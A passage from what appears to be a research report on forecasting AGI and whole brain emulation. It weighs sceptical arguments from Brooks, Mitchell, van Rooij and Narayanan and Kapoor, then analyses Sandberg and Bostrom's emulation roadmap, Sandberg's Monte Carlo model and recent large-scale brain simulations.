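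Brooks also warns against "exponentialism". When he was raising money for MIT, he showed sponsors that the storage in a $400 iPod had grown from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. By 2017, he writes, the same curve would have reached 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone had 256. (Storage in his data doubled four times in five years, which would give about 41,000 gigabytes by 2017, still far more than 256.) Growth slowed sharply once the device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and apps. Brooks thought that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was similarly poor grounds for extrapolation. It had taken thirty years to develop, and he called its success an isolated event, with no law to predict when similar successes would follow.

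In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former student of Hofstadter's, traces overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. First, people treat a narrow success as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Repeating an earlier comparison, Mitchell likens this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Second, people assume that whatever is easy for them is easy for machines, though Moravec himself had noticed that computers can play draughts like an adult long before they can see and move like a one-year-old. Third, researchers describe programs with words such as "read" and "understand", so a program that scores well on a test seems to have the human abilities those words name. Fourth, many people suppose that intelligence is all in the brain, and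 that an engineer could separate it from the body, the emotions and culture. If Mitchell is right about the fourth, an estimate of the brain's operations per second covers only part of what a human-like machine needs.

Gwern had already offered a reply in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that a single task can produce general ability if it is rich enough, and that predicting the next word of any text is such a task. To keep improving at it, a network has to learn grammar, then facts, then some of the reasoning recorded in the text. Later events fit this argument fairly well. Chatbots that accept images now answer Brooks's Frisbee questions easily. Brooks also wrote in 2017 that every new problem needed its own learning structure, but a single language model now translates, writes programs and summarises contracts. The panel that Smith reports on lists mathematics and software development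 among the fields that people had wrongly believed to be beyond AI's reach.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks argues that a language model gives "something that sounds like an answer", and recalls ChatGPT inventing Apple library functions that didn't exist. He grants that coding assistants have since improved rapidly. His description of the technology is out of date, but he is still right that a high score in one area doesn't establish competence in another.

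The scorecard is an annual review of predictions, with dates attached, that Brooks made on 1 January 2018 and has promised to grade until 2050. He thinks they have held up pretty well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. That grade is generous because language models are themselves deep learning, as his own description of their design shows.

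Brooks's results on robots are more persuasive. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), written in the summer of 2026, judged seven predictions before their deadlines and left nineteen open. In one of the seven, he had predicted that no one would deploy a robot before 2028 that could help an elderly person with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In another, he had predicted the same for a robot that could carry a parcel from a van through the front door. He reports no solid demonstration of either. Nor has any laboratory shown a robot that can cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home, which he had thought possible from 2026.

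Most of these are "no earlier than" predictions, which come true if nothing happens by the given date, and Brooks judges them himself. They are still good evidence that physical robots develop slowly, but much weaker evidence about AGI as most forecasters define it, because mental work doesn't require a robot body. The open predictions closest to this report's subject are for an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030, a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog, no earlier than 2048, and a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does, which he doesn't expect before 2050.

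In 2017 Brooks wrote that "we have no real idea yet how to build" AGI, and that people who call it limitlessly powerful are describing magic, which nobody can refute. He objects that these claims lack a mechanism. He separately bases his own dates, of 2048 and later, on decades of watching the field rather than on a model. They deserve the weight of an experienced expert's judgement, though he criticises others for relying on the same kind of evidence.

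Mitchell has kept her main position. In August 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she discussed why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026) mentions an AI test that both Mitchell and Riley used to like and now have mixed feelings about.

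She may well be right about how AI reasons, but a forecast of AI that does people's work doesn't depend on it. For example, how a machine found a proof doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The way AI reasons does matter to a forecaster if it makes the machine fail on unfamiliar work, so better tests would help.

### A proof about learning from data

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no one can produce human-like cognition by machine learning in any feasible amount of time, and they offer a theorem to support this. A sound proof would rule out one route to human-like AI, which pointing out a missing mechanism does not do.

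They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, with error-free examples of human behaviour and any learning method she likes. Only her time is limited. Each situation is a string s of n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. She draws examples from a distribution D of situations paired with behaviours, and must find a program A, with a description no longer than K, that satisfies:

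Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of choosing at random, so A only has to beat chance by a margin ε(n). Her method may fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. "Feasible" means, as usual in computer science, that the running time grows no faster than a power of n.

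The proof shows that Ingenia's method would solve a problem that computer scientists already consider infeasible. In this problem, someone receives samples and a guarantee that either a short program fits them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and must decide which is true. Earlier work had shown the problem to be NP-hard, meaning that a fast solution would give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Ingenia could run her method on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect fit must exist, and if it repeatedly failed, there was probably none. So her method can't exist unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in the class NP, which nearly all computer scientists doubt.

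Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is neither inevitable nor close, and that systems built in the near future are at best "decoys". They don't deny that cognition is computation. They want researchers to use computer models to explain the mind, and to stop treating those models as early versions of one.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the gap in the proof, which is an unjustified assumption about D. The hard problem involves samples from arbitrary distributions, including some contrived to defeat any learner, whereas Ingenia's samples come from human behaviour. To connect the two, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour contains the hard cases, which would require a precise definition of "human-like".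 They would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of any real learning system to find some patterns more readily than others. A system whose biases suit human behaviour might learn it quickly and still fail on the contrived distributions.

Guerzhoy's criticism looks decisive against the theorem as published. The proof uses no facts about people, so if it were valid, the same steps would show that no program could learn to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, which programs have done for years.

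The success of scaling also counts against the conclusion. Written text is a large sample of human behaviour, and language models choose suitable continuations far more often than chance, which is all the inequality requires. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text covers only some human situations, and that their result concerns what happens as n grows without limit. But a result about unlimited growth doesn't show what resources learning would need for situations of the size people face, so it can't rule out any particular date. Guerzhoy's reply removes a proof of impossibility, but it doesn't show that learning from data will succeed.

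### From capable machines to a changed economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, object to a different step. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from three later stages: product development, adoption by individual users, and diffusion, the slower process in which organisations and industries change how they work. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages.

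Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had changed the layout of their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. They also point out that a high mark on a bar exam is little evidence that AI can practise law, because a lawyer's work is very different from answering exam questions.

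This objection supplies a mechanism and historical evidence that it operates slowly, but it mainly concerns forecasts of economic change. If a laboratory builds an AI that outdoes every expert, or runs one faithful emulation of a human brain, the forecast event has happened even if no hospital adopts the result for thirty years. The success of scaling does not refute the objection, because scaling makes models more capable without making hospitals reorganise faster.

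Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at such tasks. A direct test could prove either prediction wrong, which makes them more useful than a general doubt about superintelligence.

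Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were adopting chatbots much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers to reorganise. The most important step in his scenario is AI companies automating their own research. They need nobody else's permission to use AI this way, so the delays in hospitals and courts would not slow that step.

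In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, the two camps agreed on a good deal, including that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of decades therefore holds only if strong AGI doesn't arrive soon, and slow diffusion isn't by itself a reason to think that it won't.

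In August 2026, Brooks estimated in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take roughly ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, while hype can build in months. Even software, he wrote, typically needs twenty years or more to scale up, and technologies that reshaped the world economy took more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo, the clear American leader, had permission to operate only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a commenter asked whether generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks answered that people always think "this time is different".

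That answer doesn't settle the question, because the cycles might be shortening, and some of Brooks's own evidence suggests that deployment can be quick. In his January scorecard, he says he failed to foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. They rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or 38% a year, even though rockets are heavy, dangerous hardware. Brooks has a stronger case when he says that people assume, without justification, that the economy will change as fast as research does.

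Some researchers would prefer to drop the subject. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", but declined to call it absurd. He thinks the debate harms young people and technological development. It could do so even if the forecasts are accurate.

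Ege Erdil, a forecaster, expects slower change than *AI 2027* predicts. He debated its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on a podcast in November 2026 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a plan.

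## How is a date for brain emulation worked out?

People who forecast brain emulation have one advantage over people who forecast AGI, because they can count the parts of an existing brain and estimate what it would take to copy them. Sandberg and Bostrom did this in their 2008 roadmap, after a two-day workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They estimated fairly carefully when the hardware would be ready, but said little about when the rest of the work would be done. In 2014 Sandberg tried to fill this gap with a model that dates hardware, scanning and neuroscience separately.

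### How fine a copy has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, meaning that details below a certain scale don't matter. A program that imitates an old games console, for example, doesn't simulate the voltages in the console's chips, because the games depend only on the bits. Lasers also have scale separation, so a physicist can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom. Turbulent fluids don't, because small swirls keep altering large ones. If brains were like turbulence, no simplified model would be a faithful copy, and emulation would be infeasible.

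Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so the roadmap sets out eleven levels. They range from level 1, where programmers would reproduce what the mind does without modelling neurons, to level 11, where they would simulate quantum interactions between molecules. The more detailed levels require more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. Scientists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but simulating all the molecules in a brain would take an enormous amount of computing. A program that replaced whole brain regions would need far less, but somebody would first have to discover what each region computes.

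In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants favoured levels 4 to 6, which run from a network of simple spiking neurons to a model that also tracks the chemicals inside them. Two people hoped that a coarser model would do. Two others thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9 until researchers learned what they could leave out. The poll influences the eventual date more than any measurement in the roadmap does, but it recorded the opinions of a small group who had come to a workshop on emulation, and only experiments can settle how much detail an emulation needs.

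### From detail to a hardware date

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing demand at a given level of detail by multiplying the number of parts by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. At level 5 they assume 10^15 compartments (small sections of neurons), 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10^22 operations per second. They then extrapolate the price of computing to find when $1 million will buy that much.

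| Level | What the model adds at this level | Operations per second | Date on the trend for ordinary computers | Date on the trend for supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, and their connections | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each compartment | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
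| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes in the cell | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

For ordinary computers, the roadmap uses this formula:

operations per second per dollar = 2.33 × 10^6 × 10^(0.88 × (year − 2007)/5.6)

The exponent means a tenfold improvement every 6.4 years. In 2007, $1 million bought about 2.3 × 10^12 operations per second, and level 5 needs 4.3 billion times more. That is 9.6 tenfold improvements, which would take 61 years and gives a date of 2068. Supercomputers were improving tenfold every 3.7 years, partly because their builders kept adding processors. Kurzweil later reported a doubling time of sixteen months, which is equivalent to a tenfold improvement every 4.4 years and would give a date of about 2050.

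Several numbers in the table are doubtful. The roadmap labels the supercomputer dates as those for a $1 million project, but they fit a project that starts with a machine costing about $100 million. With $1 million, the same formula gives dates about seven years later, moving level 5 from 2033 to 2041. At level 4, multiplying the 10^15 connections by the stated operations and updates gives 10^19, not the 10^18 in the table.

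The roadmap has a larger discrepancy at level 5. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each, the same number of compartments as in the table, but estimate a demand of only 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. This is lower than the table's figure by a factor of about 8,000, or 25 years on the trend for ordinary computers. They seem to have treated 1,200 operations as one second's work for a compartment, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same source for roughly that many operations every millisecond. Correcting this closes most of the gap.

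More recent estimates are lower than the table's for a different reason. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000, which puts a real-time emulation at 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, nearly all of them for synapses. Five may well be enough, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers often think two to five compartments capture the main interactions within a neuron. But whether five is enough is again a question about biology, and the answer moves the hardware date by about eighteen years on the slower trend.

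Sandberg and Bostrom also expected memory to be the easier requirement, with enough for levels 4 and 5 available by 2019. But by 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues had found that memory and the speed of communication between chips limit large brain simulations more than processing power does. They estimate that a single advanced chip can do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain but can hold less than a third of the necessary data. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in the roadmap that storage was growing faster than the speed of access to it, but their dates don't take this into account.

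### The parts without a price curve

Emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan and run the resulting model. The workshop agreed that scanning at levels 4 to 6 would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Software would then have to trace every neuron through the images, find the synapses, identify cell types and estimate how strongly each part responds to its inputs.

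Computers would improve even if nobody wanted to emulate a brain, because millions of people buy them for other purposes. Microscopes and image-processing software depend more on research budgets. Hardly anyone outside emulation needs to process huge numbers of tissue blocks or work out what cells do from images on a large scale, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that progress in these areas is the hardest to forecast.

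They describe estimating a model's parameters from images as the hardest and least understood problem of interpretation. Images contain some of the information, since synapses that excite a neuron usually look different from those that inhibit it. But "silent" synapses, which lack a receptor they need in order to respond, look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. Studies disagree on whether the shape of a common type of cortical cell predicts its firing pattern. Different settings of a neuron's ion channels can also produce the same activity, so even a recording may not identify the right settings.

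It is odd, then, that Sandberg and Bostrom name computing power and funding for scanning facilities as the most likely obstacles. They conclude that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. They base that date on the hardware trend and assume that researchers will have learned to interpret scans by the time the computers are ready.

### Sandberg's model

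Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drops this assumption. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the result and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results then reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with the following steps:

- C = the computing demand at a randomly chosen level of detail
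- hardware date = the first year in which M(t) × B reaches C
- scanning date = start of serious research + scanning delay
- neuroscience date = start of serious research + neuroscience delay
- emulation date = the latest of these three dates

The level is usually close to detailed electrophysiology, level 5 in the roadmap, with a spread of about one level. B is the money available for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, and each tenfold range within those limits is equally likely. M(t) is the computing power available per dollar in year t. For each scenario, Sandberg drew a random sample of historical prices and fitted an S-shaped curve to it, which rises steeply and then levels off.

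Research on industrial-scale scanning starts sometime in the 30 years after 2014. The scanning delay averages ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience delay, which covers learning to turn a scan into a working model, has a standard deviation of 30 years.

This example uses the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers instead of the S-shaped curve to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the model draws level 5, so that C is 10^22, and a budget of $100 million. Each dollar then has to buy 10^14 operations per second. In 2007 it bought 2.33 × 10^6, so computing has to become 43 million times cheaper. That is 7.6 tenfold steps of 6.4 years each, so the hardware arrives in about 2056. Suppose also that serious research starts in 2030, with a scanning delay of 12 years and a neuroscience delay of 35. Scanning is then ready in 2042 and neuroscience, the last of the three, in 2065,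 which is when emulation arrives.

In this scenario the computers are ready nine years before the neuroscience, and by 2065 the necessary machine costs only about $3.3 million. If neuroscience had taken 15 years instead of 35, emulation would have arrived in 2056, and even faster progress in neuroscience would not have brought it forward. If emulating the brain had required level 6, the hardware would not have been ready until about 2075, and emulation would have arrived then.

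### What the model predicts

In version 1.2, the final version of the model, emulation arrives by 2064 in half of the scenarios where it ever arrives. It arrives by 2053 in a quarter of them and by 2080 in three quarters. The chance of emulation before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware is the last piece to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

In 20% of scenarios the hardware never becomes good enough. Sandberg warns against reading this as a serious estimate of the chance of failure. If the 20% were right, though, 2064 would be the median only for scenarios where the hardware does become good enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 would be 40%. It would reach 50% in about 2072. These figures leave out the possibility that emulation fails for another reason, such as a lack of scale separation. Sandberg thought nobody could put a number on that possibility.

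Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computer prices, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with an exponential curve, which never levels off.

| | Main version | Nordhaus prices | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of arrivals by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| 50% of arrivals by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| 75% of arrivals by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Does not happen |
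| Usual last piece to arrive | Hardware | Neuroscience | Hardware |

The Nordhaus prices give an earlier median because the model calculates it only from the scenarios that succeed. More than half fail, including many of the most demanding ones, which might otherwise have arrived late. The earlier median therefore does not make the forecast more optimistic. With the failures included, the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25%, and there is no median date.

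Hanson objected to the S-shaped curve when Sandberg was still using the Nordhaus prices. Under this curve, the cost of computing approaches a permanent floor, in many scenarios by about 2040. If the floor is too high for emulation, growing a brain in a womb will remain cheaper than computing one for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson found this very implausible. He could accept physical limits and slower progress, but not that the cost of artificial computing would soon stop falling permanently while still far above that of biology. He also pointed out that a fixed limit on the budget amounts to assuming that economic growth stops.

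Budget growth matters little while computing is improving quickly. A budget growing at 3% a year takes about 78 years to increase tenfold, whereas computing improves tenfold in 6.4 years on the slower trend. Once computing stops improving, only a growing budget can make emulation affordable, so including budget growth changes the forecast from "never" to "in a century or two".

The floor itself is more defensible than Hanson allowed, at least for very detailed emulations. As a commenter replied to him, simulating proteins in detail could always take more resources than using real ones, even if computers aren't worse than brains in general. Erasing a bit also requires a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. If each operation erases a thousand bits at room temperature, a level 5 emulation running at the limit would use about 29 kilowatts, which is affordable. A level 9 emulation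 would use nearly 3,000 gigawatts, comparable with the world's electricity supply. Engineers might avoid the limit with reversible computing, which doesn't erase bits, but it's not certain that they can. Hanson's objection is therefore strong for the levels that the workshop favoured and weaker for the most detailed ones.

Sandberg accepted that assuming a minimum cost was not obviously right, and the exponential curve drops that assumption. The median date then moves 51 years later, to 2115, although removing the minimum might be expected to bring emulation closer. A single exponential fitted to many decades of slower progress largely misses the faster improvement after 2000, whereas the S-shaped curve can follow that improvement before levelling off. A forecaster could also join several exponentials, but Sandberg notes that placing a bend near the end of the data allows almost any rate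 of future progress.

Sandberg says that other data and curves don't change his conclusions drastically, which is true of the Nordhaus median but hardly of a delay of half a century. Even in the main version, 90% of the curves give between 1.3 × 10^9 and 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar in 2100. To reach the upper figure, a dollar would have to buy about three trillion kilograms of the best atom-based computer that Sandberg's own physical limits allow. This absurd upper end has little effect on the forecast date, since hardware is no obstacle in those scenarios, but it shows that a century of good price data only loosely constrains forecasts for the next century.

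Sandberg finds emulation unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than 10^27 MIPS, which he describes as roughly the protein level. That is 10^33 instructions per second, ten million times the roadmap's figure for proteins. If he used this higher figure in the model, and not just in the description, the model overstates how often hardware is an obstacle.

### Measured inputs and guessed ones

Past computer prices are measurements, and the numbers of neurons and synapses are rough measurements. The number of operations needed per compartment comes from known equations, but the number of compartments is uncertain. The level of detail comes from the workshop poll. Sandberg chose the budget limits himself and suggests replacing them with data on real research funding.

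He chose the scanning delay by comparing scanning with the human genome project, which is reasonable because both involve scaling up a known measurement. He had no similar comparison for neuroscience. Researchers can't tell which past projects resemble interpreting a scan until they know what kind of problem it is, and by then the comparison will be too late to be useful.

Sandberg writes that the model mostly combines probability distributions that are "the author's own guesses", and he advises readers to be very sceptical of its predictions. The guesses matter most when neuroscience arrives last, which happens in 35% of scenarios in the main version and 51% with the Nordhaus prices. In those scenarios the emulation date is a guessed starting year plus a guessed delay, and the price data only show that the computers were ready earlier. Running 100,000 scenarios smooths the curve but adds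 no information about how long neuroscience will take.

The model may also leave out an important requirement. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, says that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that the rest may contain bottlenecks. Emulation has to wait for the slowest requirement, so adding another can only make the predicted date later or leave it unchanged. Suppose three technologies each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2060. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is only 12.5%, and a fourth with the same odds would halve that. Sandberg's scanning and neuroscience dates share a starting year, so they are more likely to fall close together, which reduces this effect.

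A forecast can leave out some requirements without harm. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) includes a simulated body and environment among its four requirements, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would need.

Learning is a more serious problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the critical uncertainty is how synapses change over hours and days. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. Researchers can't watch synapses change in an intact brain because imaging methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure the results. Nobody knows how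 many measurements they would need, but the post estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

A mechanism that includes a guess is still more useful than a bare date such as 2064, because a forecaster can update one part without discarding the rest. For example, if every year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely to be Sandberg's starting year, the average start was 2029. But in 2026, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* still presents a facility for industrial-scale brain mapping as an idea. Ruling out the years up to 2026 moves the average start to about 2035 and makes the scanning and neuroscience dates about six years later.

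In this model, the amount of warning depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is hardware, researchers should be able to emulate smaller animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human, so there will be plenty of warning. If it is neuroscience, the field may seem stuck for decades until a breakthrough comes. By then computing may be so cheap that $1 million pays for many emulations at once, and the economic effects would be sudden.

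Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, has since made a forecast that depends more on data and money than on computing. He thinks the main difficulty is collecting enough biological data to set the parameters of the model neurons. He expects a convincing emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he suggests a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He estimates that the wiring map alone for the first human brain would cost about $100 billion at current prices, so his budget assumes costs will fall considerably.

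He calls these figures optimistic and says human brain emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than forecast. That range covers most of Sandberg's distribution, so twelve more years of research have not narrowed the forecast much. The newer forecast's main advantage is that its first step is close enough to test, and repeated failure with flies would be a reason to lengthen the neuroscience delay.

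Sandberg's model has no separate term for AI that could do the research. Schons expects AI to speed up some of the work, but not the chemistry or tissue handling. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that human emulation would take at least six months, and more probably over a year, even with superintelligent help. If superintelligence came first, Sandberg's guess of decades for neuroscience would therefore be far too long, and the date of emulation would depend mainly on the date of superintelligence.

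## Has progress in brain simulation and mapping matched the forecasts?

Some of the deadlines for simulating a human brain have already passed. At the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his team could build a human brain within ten years. He had founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to model the rat cortex in detail. Nobody had a working model of a human brain by 2019, and nobody has one now. Computers have become roughly large enough to run a model the size of a human brain, but researchers still lack the measurements needed to make such a model resemble a real brain.

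### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project delivered

Markram's team started before anyone had mapped a large piece of cortex synapse by synapse, so they had to build their wiring from statistics. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the team placed cell bodies of 60 types in a virtual block of tissue at the densities anatomists had measured. They gave each cell a branching shape based on reconstructed neurons and adjusted its ion channels until it fired like cells in a dish. Wherever one cell's output fibre passed close enough to another cell's branches, the software made a connection. It then removed many connections to match the density of synapses in real tissue.

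The main recent release, in 2024, covered 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons.

The model's spontaneous activity and its response to simulated whisker movements resembled those of living tissue, but these tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The block represents a part of the cortex outside the main whisker area, so some of the data used to check it came from a different area. The team also recreated five laboratory experiments, but had used two of them to calibrate the model. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the method produces a possible connectome with the right statistics, not the connectome of any actual rat. Many different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce the same overall activity, so a match doesn't show that the settings are right.

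Markram later helped found the Human Brain Project, a programme funded largely by the European Union that ran from 2013 to 2023. One of its goals, according to *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, was to develop infrastructure for simulating a "draft human brain model". This target was more modest than Markram's, because a team can finish the infrastructure without having a brain model to run on it. The programme produced a shared set of data and computing services called EBRAINS, but no working simulation of a human brain.

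### Reaching the neuron count

Other groups have since run networks the size of a human brain, although they simplify each neuron far more than Blue Brain did.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Average connection patterns from anatomical studies |
| Human brain (Digital Twin Brain), 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | MRI and PET scans |
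| Rat cortex (Blue Brain), 2024 | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Closeness of the modelled branches |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku), 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Databases of cell types and of links between regions |
| Human brain (CerebroSim), 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | MRI scans, then random connections |

Large simulations have also become faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites an earlier network of 1.86 billion neurons that took 41 minutes to simulate one second on Japan's K computer. The cerebellum model took just under ten minutes on the same machine. The Digital Twin Brain took 65 to 119 seconds, depending on how often its neurons fired, on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics chips.

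In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* predicted that the supercomputers of the 2020s would be about a hundred times as powerful as the K computer and able to run a realistic spiking model of the whole brain. The prediction about computing power was roughly right. Sources disagree about whether anyone has simulated a whole brain. *CORTEX* (2024), published a year after the Digital Twin Brain paper, says that nobody had done so at human scale. Igarashi, in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, also says that nobody had managed it by 2024, and attributes this to a shortage of both computing power and measurements.

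The mouse simulation is much smaller but more detailed. Scientists at the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications ran it on Fugaku, the K computer's successor (Dueweke, 2025). They divided each neuron into many compartments and tracked the flow of ions through them, in 86 connected regions at rest. The simulation covers the whole cortex, which has about an eighth of the neurons in a mouse's brain. The team took the cells' properties from laboratory measurements but could not copy the synapses, because nobody has mapped those of a whole mouse cortex. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, calls it "a technical milestone", which seems fair.

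A simulation's neuron count is a poor measure of its success. The cerebellum takes up only a tenth of the human brain's volume but contains about 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons, so a model of the cerebellum alone can reach four-fifths of the whole brain's neuron count. The 2021 model did so, but its makers tested it on only one behaviour, an eye reflex.

The Digital Twin Brain covers every region, but its makers had little information about the wiring. Like Feng and colleagues, they used scans to set the number of neurons in each block and the odds of a connection between two blocks. Each block is three millimetres across and holds about two million neurons on average. The team could have redrawn the individual connections at random using the same odds, and the model would have fitted the scans about as well. Doing the same to a living brain would presumably erase most of what its owner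 had learned. The model also has fewer than 600 synapses per neuron on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

The team tuned the model to fMRI scans, which track blood flow and average over hundreds of thousands of neurons. After tuning, the simulated signals correlated with real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. That is a good fit, but the model had been tuned to the same kind of data. A stricter test would be to silence chosen neurons and predict how the others respond, but nobody has the human recordings to check such a prediction.

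Igarashi extrapolates trends in supercomputers, cell classification, connectomics and brain recording to estimate when researchers will be able to simulate whole brains at the cellular level. The estimates are about 2034 for a mouse, about 2044 for a marmoset and probably later than 2044 for a human. This forecast improves on those that consider only hardware because it includes trends in brain measurement. But emulation also requires working out a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and none of these trends measures how well anyone can do that. Neuroscientists who gave dates for emulation in *What are memories made of?* were more cautious, with a median of 2065 for the mouse.

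### Recording and wiring in five animals

Zanichelli and colleagues judge progress by what researchers can record, map and model in five species.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at the same time | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About half | About ten complete maps | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80%, once a second | Whole brains imaged but not fully checked | Holding position in moving water |
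| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Large areas, but deep cells blur together | Complete maps | Feeding, grooming and some vision |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | 1 cubic millimetre, or a millionth of the brain | Large-scale activity, with estimated wiring |

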